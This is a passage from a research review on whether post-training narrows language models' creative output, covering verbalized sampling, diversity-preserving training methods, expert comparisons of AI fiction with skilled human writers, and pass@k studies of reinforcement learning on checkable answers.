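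Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias in people's ratings, proposed such a prompt, which they call *verbalized sampling*. A user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one story. They explain that the most likely answer depends on the request. If a user asks for a joke about coffee, the most likely answer is one stock joke, but if the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a list that covers a range of jokes. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10%, and lowering that limit gives more variety.

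The researchers tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes with several leading models of 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. When software compared the meanings of the answers, they were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers to ordinary prompts. One task was to write a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three sample stories from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara has left her partner. With verbalized sampling, one story has a friend emailing to say he is moving to Patagonia, in another the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third a DJ collapses in the middle of a song.

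People on Prolific noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, which matches the increase for poems. People scored how different the answers were, while another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored their quality. By Claude's scores, the basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, and more so for smaller models. When larger models reasoned first or produced the list over several turns, they did slightly better than with ordinary requests.

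The researchers tested how much of the base model's variety the prompt recovers, using poems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its Tülu 3 checkpoints. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%. After DPO, the score with verbalized sampling was 66.8% of the base model's, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests.

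Since nobody retrained the model, tuning can't have destroyed its ability to write those more varied poems. But the prompt may do more than recover variety the model had before tuning. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, and for jokes a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. Some of the missing third may be good poetry that the tuned model can no longer write, and some may be nonsense from the base model that isn't worth recovering.

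A model's *ceiling* is the best work it can produce with any prompt, so these results suggest that tuning lowers the ceiling less than you would guess from a chatbot's default answers. They don't show that the best of the recovered poems are good.

### Changing which answers training rewards

Ordinary preference tuning does nothing to help a rare answer catch up with an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that would fix this. A developer sets a quality threshold and picks a reference answer above it. Every answer above the threshold then gets

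new reward = reference answer's reward + β × ln(π₀(reference answer) ÷ π₀(this answer)),

where π₀ is again the starting model's probability. The rarer an answer was, the larger its bonus. In the RLHF solution the bonus exactly cancels the answer's starting probability, so the ideal tuned model gives every answer above the threshold equally often.

In the earlier example, the starting model gave a common good answer 15% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. With β at 0.1 and the common answer as the reference, the rare one would get a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27. After ideal training, the model would give the two answers equally often. But the method spreads a model's output over acceptable work, so a superb answer would get no advantage over one that barely passed. A great story that the reward model scored below the threshold would get no bonus.

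Developers can also leave the reward alone and change the pairs that a model learns from. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write many answers to each prompt and a reward model score them. DPO normally contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, but they contrasted the most unusual high-scoring answer with the most ordinary low-scoring one.

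When the task was to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title, this gave 74.6% more variety than ordinary DPO, with a quality score 6.4% lower. The gain for full stories was much smaller. An unchanged Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, 16 for each title. A setting controls how far an answer's score can fall below the best and still count as high:

| Source of the word lists | Different words across the 16 stories | Reward model's score |
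|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| New pairs, 10% setting | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New pairs, 30% setting | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New pairs, 50% setting | 921 | 0.1528 |

The 30% setting, which gave the 74.6% gain for word lists, gave stories with only 15% more distinct words than DPO. Each increase in variety also came with a lower score from the reward model. No people rated these stories, so a lower score could mean worse writing or just writing that was unusual for that model.

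Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all the pairs but factored in how much each answer differs from others to the same prompt, so that the model learns more from rare good answers. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched a set of human writing in variety and came close to GPT-4o in quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more variety for a 5% drop in a quality score based on Reddit. Given a line telling a trembling lover that he is now king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model's stories included one about bear princes and another set underwater. Human testers supported the results, but the 5% figure comes from a reward model.

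A third approach rewards creativity directly. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) used more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity to train models to produce work that was novel, varied and surprising as well as good. These models beat GPT-4o in automated and human evaluations. *CreativeInstruct* later found that a Llama model trained this way wrote more varied stories than the ordinary tuned version. It scored slightly higher for general writing quality (6.09 against 5.93 out of 10) but lower for relevance to the prompt (3.09 against 3.99 out of 5).

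All of these methods need some definition of "different", and a poor one can reward the wrong thing. *Entropy*, a standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, goes up just as much when a model rewords one plot as when it invents a second. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, therefore combine entropy with a penalty for answers that resemble each other. They prove that, under certain conditions, training with both settles on a stable mix of answers instead of collapsing to one. Their work is about reasoning, though, and a stable mix may not contain any excellent answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, also train for both quality and variety of meaning.

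Even measures of variety in meaning can miss similarities that readers notice in stories. For example, stories with different settings and characters might all move from grief to acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became more uniform in how their emotions rise and fall and in what kind of opening they have, even when the models were trained with methods meant to preserve variety.

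### Learning from the base model or from many people

*CreativeInstruct*, published in August 2026, trains a tuned model on text written partly by its base model. The researchers first had the two models write texts together. The tuned model supplied the punctuation and the words where one choice was clearly the most likely, while the base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible. Markers showed which passages came from the base model. The researchers then fine-tuned the tuned model on 12,000 of these texts, so that it learned to write the markers and switch into the freer style on its own.

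For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, variety of meaning rose by 48% and variety of plot by 49%. Three students compared sets of five stories and judged the new model's set more creative 70.3% of the time. They judged it more varied only 57.4% of the time, which could easily be chance with 50 prompts.

The results for quality depend on the measure. The scorer from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which was trained on professional writers' edits to AI-written paragraphs, gave four of the five models higher scores after the training. Llama's rose from 5.93 to 6.65, still far below the 8.9 for award-winning authors, although those were different kinds of text. The score of the best model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 7.39 to 6.32, possibly because it had to be trained on an older model's texts, as its own base version isn't public. GPT-5 mini rated all five models' stories as less coherent and less relevant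 to the prompt than before. The training may have improved the writing, but it didn't clearly improve the stories overall.

Supervised fine-tuning itself can restore variety if the examples are varied enough. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (September 2026) took four small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question matched, and divided that by how often two people's answers matched. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means that the model repeats itself more.

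Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The fourth model had started near 1, but a small amount of training made it worse on one survey, raising its ratio to 2.2 before more training brought it back down.

The researchers repeated the experiment with programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Before training, two of the models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and two wrote programs that were less alike. Training moved all four toward the human level of variety, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's output less varied. This fits the suspicion that Olmo 3 lost variety because it was trained on examples written by only a few AI models.

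But a model can match people's variety without matching their best work. A model that perfectly imitated a large group of amateur writers would be as varied as they are and, on average, no better. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test fiction.

### Whether the best answers get better

Some evidence from mathematics, where answers can be checked, suggests that extra variety leads to better work. Zhang and colleagues had two models invent 1,000 competition problems each, then trained smaller models on the problems with worked solutions. Before training, the smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8%. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling and 37.5% with problems from its multi-turn version.

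*CreativeInstruct* reports a similar benefit. After identical reinforcement learning on mathematics, an ordinary tuned model scored 43.8% on a set of competition problems and a model first given the creativity training scored 47.8%, though the two had scored about the same beforehand. A plausible reason is that more varied attempts gave the training more correct solutions to reinforce. Both results are averages, so they don't show that either method let a model solve its hardest problems.

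For fiction, more variety could improve the best work a lot or not at all. In the earlier illustration, the tuned model's stories average 65 with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a remedy lowers the average to 63 but raises the standard deviation to 8. With a perfect judge, the expected best of a thousand stories rises from about 81 to 89. If the remedy lowers the average by the same amount but varies only what the stories are about, the standard deviation stays at 5 and the expected best falls to about 79. The usual measures of variety don't distinguish between these two cases.

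None of these studies had expert readers judge the best of many drafts. West and Potts came closest, but they used five short poems per model and ordinary readers. In *CreativeInstruct*, the students saw five stories picked at random, and in most of the other work a reward model or a chatbot judged the output. A proper test would draw hundreds of stories from a base model, its tuned version and a version with one of these remedies, and have skilled readers pick the best few from each. Other skilled readers would then compare those stories without knowing which model wrote them.

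## Fiction and poetry judged against skilled human writers

Skilled readers have compared models' fiction with the work of trained and professional writers in several experiments. They nearly always read one draft per prompt instead of the best of hundreds, so the results describe a model's ordinary output and may understate how well it can write at its best. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

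### The first tests against professionals

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted a psychological test of creative thinking to judge finished stories. Ten creative writers applied the resulting 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. The comparison favored the professionals, because their stories had already been published, while each model had to write a story from a summary of one of them.

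*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Patricio Pron, a novelist who has won major prizes for fiction in Spanish. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. The model wrote one version in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars scored the results from 0 to 3. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice the model's score. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, against 0.63 for the model in English and 0.36 in Spanish.

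GPT-4's texts got the top score for creativity in 11 of 360 judgements, or about 3%. No text got it from two critics, and some of those scores may reflect one critic's generosity. When GPT-4 worked from Pron's titles instead of its own, its scores rose by 57% for originality of style and by 45% for suitability for an anthology. A few words from a good writer improved the whole text, much as an opening paragraph by a physicist can lead a model to write like one. Even with Pron's titles, the model's average for originality of style was less than half of his.

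A study of poetry seemed to find the opposite, but its judges had no special training. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had GPT-3.5 imitate ten famous poets and asked readers to compare the imitations with real poems. The readers guessed which were which slightly worse than chance and rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suspect that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence.

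### Training a model on one author's books

The most informative experiment is the contest described earlier, in which 28 trained writers and three models from 2024 imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, in passages of up to 450 words. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon reported it in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026.

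In the first part, the writers and the models got the same instructions: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The researchers took that account from a real passage by the author. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

In the second part, the researchers further trained one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, making a separate version for each. They bought the e-books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained each version to produce the author's actual words from the descriptions. This is supervised fine-tuning, which here used published prose as examples and involved no ratings. The researchers excluded the passages that the test was based on from the training. Each model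 wrote one passage, which readers compared with three by the human writers.

Three of the trained writers and about 20 of the 516 general readers judged each pair blind. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage, and in others they chose the one that better captured the author's style, with the author's own passage alongside.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage a share p of the time, then

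odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ p) = (p ÷ (1 − p))².

A value of 1 means no preference. The square makes the numbers look more dramatic than the choices behind them. For instance, an odds ratio of 4 means that readers chose the AI passage two times in three. In the table, the percentages for fine-tuned models are the researchers' own, and those for plain prompting follow from the formula:

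| Readers and question | Odds ratio, plain prompting | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

After fine-tuning, the experts reversed their preference on both style and quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's figure of 62% for the experts after fine-tuning counts the majority verdict on each pair instead of single judgements. The result is much firmer for style than for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' view of quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so their preference for the AI passages may be very slight. But even a tie with trained writers would be a big change from losing nearly three times in four.

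Some of that change may have other causes. The first part pooled three models and 50 authors, while the second used only GPT-4o and 30 authors, with a single AI passage for each. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the quality votes for 24 of the 30 authors, typically by about 13 percentage points. Because this compares results for the same author, the change of authors can't explain the increase. But these figures pool all the readers, and general readers cast about seven eighths of the votes in the second part, so the figures don't show how consistent the experts were from one author to the next.

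### An ability hidden by the default style

The experts' reversal is hard to reconcile with the ceiling claim, at least for short passages. GPT-4o learned to write largely by imitating text, and more imitation was enough for it to match or slightly surpass trained writers. No one picked the winning passages from hundreds of drafts.

The small amount of extra training suggests that it brought out an ability GPT-4o already had rather than teaching it to write well. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the researchers' price of $25 per million tokens, the remaining $78 pays for about three million tokens of training, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Authors with more text didn't get noticeably better models either, though one might expect them to if the books had been teaching GPT-4o to write from scratch.

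This result doesn't quite establish that GPT-4o's ceiling was that high before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model. A small amount of training was enough to produce these passages, but prompting the original GPT-4o with 20 excerpts by the right author was not, and perhaps no prompt would have been.

The experiment also gives some idea of why the experts disliked certain AI passages. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from plain prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. In the first part of the experiment, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the experts liked it. The density of clichés explained about 16% of this link, and almost none after fine-tuning. Two other measured features brought the total to only about 25%, so most of the link remains unexplained. In the University of Michigan's *When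 AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon describes over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness.

General readers didn't mind these habits. They already preferred the prompted passages for quality, and their taste is probably closer to that of the people AI companies pay to rate answers. The result fits the tuning claim well, because a style that pleases ordinary readers kept the model from writing work that experts would have liked better. But the researchers never tested GPT-4o's base model, so they can't tell whether the default style came from human ratings or from the examples in supervised fine-tuning, which narrowed the Olmo models so much.

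Dhillon mentions that the fine-tuned model still struggled to capture Tony Tulathimutte's style. He suggests that Tulathimutte had written too few books, although the amount of text made little difference across the 30 authors. More convincingly, he also points out that Tulathimutte's fiction relies on transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone, and that a model's version easily becomes generic or sanitized. Developers train assistants to avoid all three, so a little fine-tuning may not be enough to undo that training.

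Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some decided that the purpose of writing lies more in process and intention than in aesthetic quality. Before the reveal, the writers had been free to choose the human passages for any reason and often didn't, which is some evidence against the objection that the blind test missed what they valued.

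### Imitating a voice and inventing one

The contest was also an odd one for the human writers, because they had to imitate someone else's voice, while novelists spend years developing their own. The fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers received 20 excerpts, though some of them presumably knew the books well. Readers compared the AI passages with those of the trained writers, but never judged whether an AI passage was better written than the original by Han Kang or Margaret Atwood.

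Neither the human writers nor the models had to invent much, because the author they were imitating supplied the voice and a description of the original passage supplied the events. Finding the words was still real work, but novelists whose books last have usually invented the voice and events too. Melville had published five books by 1850, and a perfect imitation of them would have been another sea story like *White-Jacket*, not *Moby-Dick*. No one has shown that fine-tuning a model on existing books can produce a voice as distinctive as the ones it copies.

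There is some evidence that models' ideas are typical even apart from their prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 72 models judge separately who thought of a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. Some of the texts were stories that a model had thought up and a person had written in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of these cases, and it never attributed the ideas to a model in the sample of wholly human texts. The other leading closed models recognised them in only 30% to 80% of cases, so the result depends a good deal on the judge. Still, the events and their arrangement seem to make a model's story recognisable even after a person has rewritten every sentence.

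AI fiction may fall short partly because it explains too much. The StoryScope study found that narrators in AI stories state the theme outright 77% of the time, according to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad*. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool developed with writers, repeats older complaints that models' stories rely on tropes, lack subtext, and have moralistic, predictable endings. It adds that newer models' creative writing appears to be improving.

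The default style hasn't disappeared. Desai and colleagues collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, and Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is slightly surprising given the evidence that different companies' models give the same answers, but two writers can both choose a river as a metaphor for time and still write recognisably different sentences. Being recognisable isn't a fault in itself, and people don't treat it as one in human authors. The same researchers found that Claude Fable 5.2 could often name the human author of a story if that author was famous enough.

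### What general readers prefer

Larger studies have also found that general readers like AI prose. In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not* in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. In their first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it.

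Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging. Their ratings were also about 3% higher when they thought a person had written the story. The best-rated combination was therefore an AI story falsely labeled as human, as the publisher noted in a statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

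In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. They were right 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other. If each guess was a choice between two answers, 39% is well below chance and would mean that many readers mistook the AI story for the human one. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

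Marketplace's programme *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), broadcast on 2 December, was also based on this research, so it shouldn't be counted as a second study with the same result.

The study had many readers but only three stories on each side, so it is weaker evidence for comparing people with models than it looks. With three better human stories, the result might have been the reverse. The differences were also small, though they fit with what general readers said in the experiment on authors' styles, where many praised a passage for being easy to follow. Weisberg said that AI writing tends to be clearer and more direct, and that the AI stories usually stated their themes while the human ones left readers to infer them. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who wasn't involved, told reporters that models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive person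 who appeals to almost everyone. That is close to the claim about tuning, except that the readers in this study liked the result.

In March 2026, the *New York Times* published a quiz in which people compared passages by AI and by human writers. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. With that many people, chance can't explain the difference from 50%, but readers who chose to take the quiz aren't a random sample, and the choice of passages could easily move the result by a few points.

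### Labels and machine judges

A fair comparison has to hide who wrote each piece. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers enjoyed a piece of writing less when they believed that AI was involved, even when the text was identical. The researchers tried changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably removed the effect. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports the same effect whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the story. Someone who reads a chatbot's story in the chat window is therefore likely to underrate it.

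AI judges err in the opposite direction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people judged stories by humans and by models on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing the source. They rated the two sets of stories about equally, though the AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration. When a language model judged the same stories, it scored the AI ones significantly higher on all 11 aspects. On some aspects it gave every AI story the same score, even though different models had written them.

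This is a reason to discount several results on restoring variety that relied on an AI judge to decide which stories were better. A judge that can't tell one AI story from another can't pick the best of a thousand. It may also reward the habits that put experts off, and training on its scores could strengthen those habits even if no human reader wanted them.

### Prizes, publishers and sales

Literary prizes are hard to use as a test of whether a model can write at the highest level, because juries usually don't know when a model is involved and the public often can't find out afterwards. Desai and colleagues recount a dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, in which critics in May 2026 accused the eventual winner of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. An investigation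 cleared the author, and the story went on to win the overall prize, so the case provides no evidence that a model can win one.

A few months later, Desai and colleagues tested newer language models as detectors of AI-written text on 36,427 documents and found the best of them about as accurate as specialised detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and misclassified one of 9,687 human-written ones. That accuracy might make it easier to keep AI-written entries out of prizes. But the study doesn't establish how well a detector would do on text from a model fine-tuned on an author's books, and Pangram missed nearly all such passages in the earlier experiment.

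Publishers' decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. If an editor bought a novel on its merits and a model turned out to have written it, that would be strong evidence of professional quality. Marketplace reports that authors have lost publishing deals, or had books withdrawn from sale, after accusations of using AI. But an accusation doesn't establish who wrote a book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* covers a novelist who says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote her book herself.

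Sales don't reveal much about quality either. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes another study by Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles. Books with signs of AI use sold less well than books written by people. Readers may have liked them less, or their publishers may have put less effort into covers and marketing. Authors in this market can also make money from volume as well as from quality. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes the romance novelist Coral Hart, who found that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who can release a new book at least once a month.

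### From a page to a novel

The experiments in which models did well against trained writers used passages of a page or two, or short stories. A 100,000-word novel is as long as 222 passages of 450 words, and they have to fit together. If each passage had a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, the book would have only about an 11% chance of containing no contradictions. An editor can fix contradictions, but it is harder to fix a plot that goes nowhere or a character who is equally interesting on every page and never changes.

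Researchers have generated whole books, but hardly anyone seems to have read them in full. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of how to detect AI authorship, had models write books averaging 49,000 words and asked people to judge five random passages from each. If each passage were 450 words long, they would have seen less than 5% of a book. Their agreement was only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect, and the researchers mainly wanted to check that the text was reasonable. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extended this kind of work to several languages, again with five passages per book and two volunteer readers for each. Readers can notice clumsy prose in such a sample, but they can't tell whether the book's ending follows from its beginning.

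*From Personas to Plot* (2026) compares ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, with two small AI models as the main judges. The researchers checked a sample of the judges' comments against the relevant parts of the stories and generally found them justified. This check doesn't show whether the stories are good as a whole.

*SAGE* (2026) compares models' stories with literary classics and commercial genre fiction. It reports that models do better at skills they can learn by reproducing patterns than at skills that require the writer to take a stance, which fits the difference between imitating a voice and having one. A language model made these judgements too, so they may also be biased toward AI stories. If they are, the real gap between models and human writers may be wider.

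Some models still have trouble writing long texts. For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), researchers generated 8,000 stories and had to prompt the models chapter by chapter. They dropped five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, which kept breaking off, repeating themselves or switching languages. Those models are fairly small and old, so their failures are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

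Dhillon is fairly confident that an author's voice will carry over to longer work, because readers notice it within a few lines. He is less sure about plot, pacing and character development over tens of thousands of words, which he and his colleagues are now studying. For now, he expects that a writer would realistically work one scene at a time, editing the model's draft and giving it new directions before moving on to the next. A good novel written this way would be hard to count as a win for either the model or human writers, because the person would have made many of the choices that hold it together.

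## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds ability

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a model's answers in place of a human reader. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) rewards only correctness, so the claim that training on human feedback pulls models toward mediocrity doesn't directly apply to it, though a model's answers can still become more alike.

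Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) clearly raises the share of problems a model answers correctly. People disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems that the base model never could, or only makes it quicker to find solutions that the base model would have reached with enough tries.

### Solving a problem at least once

Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, then

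pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right, and researchers average it over all the problems in a set. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. For larger k, the score is what the model would get if a perfect judge chose among its k answers to each problem.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 70 of them, a base model is right 30% of the time and a model trained with RLVR 80% of the time. On 20 harder ones, the base model is right 1% of the time and the trained model only 0.1%. Neither ever solves the last ten. This is how many problems each model would solve on average:

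| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 56 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 83 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 90 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does far better than the base model. With 100 attempts, the base model leads because it occasionally solves problems that the trained model almost never solves. By 10,000 attempts they are level, so a base model's lead at 100 may only mean that training made some solutions less likely, not that it reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

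Training on correct answers can make some correct answers rarer, even though at the optimum of the RLHF formula, with rewards of 1 and 0, right answers become more likely relative to wrong ones on every problem. The loss must therefore come from how real training works. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training then has no successful attempt to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and may teach it to drop the unusual approach that the hard problem needed.

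### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. Most of the RLVR versions were trained on school and competition problems. The six tests ranged from school word problems to AIME, a hard American contest. The base and trained models got the same prompt without worked examples, which probably hurt the base models, since they often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

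The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Two models trained with other versions of RLVR led the base model by nearly 30% at first but still ended up behind. The pattern was the same on tests of programming and of mathematics with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

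The team also followed one training run. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. For two of the contest problems, the researchers checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own more likely answers, so the trained model didn't seem to be using reasoning that was new to the base model.

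Several obvious fixes didn't close the gap:

- The researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its choices were as random as the base model's. This helped slightly.
- They increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this raises the chance of seeing at least one right answer from 8% to 28%. Pass@k improved a little, but the base model still won in the end.
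- They added a small penalty for moving away from the base model, which one might expect to protect its rare solutions. Pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 got much worse.

Imitation did better than reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its own base model whether both were given few attempts or many. The base model's results therefore weren't a fixed limit for a model of that size. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale RLVR, but this doesn't settle whether RLVR gave it new abilities, because its own base model may already have been able to find those solutions.

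### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 tries. A base model that writes a thousand muddled solutions could therefore look more capable than it is.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right and checked whether the reasoning was valid. On the school test, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 such problems and gave valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six.

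Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result on the school problems. Six AIME problems are too few to support much of a conclusion about harder problems. The programming tests are better evidence because a random guess has almost no chance of passing them, though wrong programs sometimes pass a standard set of tests.

### Whether longer training would change the result

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning remains limited by that of their base models. This fairly describes the models they tested, but by late 2026 it is weak evidence of what RLVR can do in general. One of their coding models trained for only 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, with a method meant to produce steady gains over many thousands of steps.

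Steady gains alone wouldn't prove the critics wrong, however. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, accuracy after RLVR was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so a longer run could raise accuracy by 40 points without the model solving any problem that the base model couldn't solve within 256 attempts. To show that training had added ability, researchers would have to find problems that the trained model solves and the base model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

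The choice of problems may matter more than the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a model can go beyond the abilities of its base model through a curriculum, in which it works up to hard problems through easier ones. By the time it reaches the hard problems, some of its attempts may succeed, and training can then reinforce them.

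### Combining skills the model already has

A model could also solve new problems by combining old skills. In the experiments with invented facts, models trained only by imitation usually failed to combine the two facts needed for an answer, even when they had learned both.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 7 and 8 make 50 as (7 × 8) − (2 × 3). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they hadn't practised. They learned balanced expressions like the one above first, and kept having trouble with some deeply nested ones.

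*Composition-RL* (2026) tested something similar on mathematics problems. The researchers joined problems so that the answer to the first was needed to solve the second. They then tested models on chains of three, which were longer than any in training. This is the average accuracy over eight attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | RLVR on separate problems | RLVR on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
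| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on short chains clearly carried over to longer ones. But these results are averages, so the base models might still have solved the longer chains occasionally.

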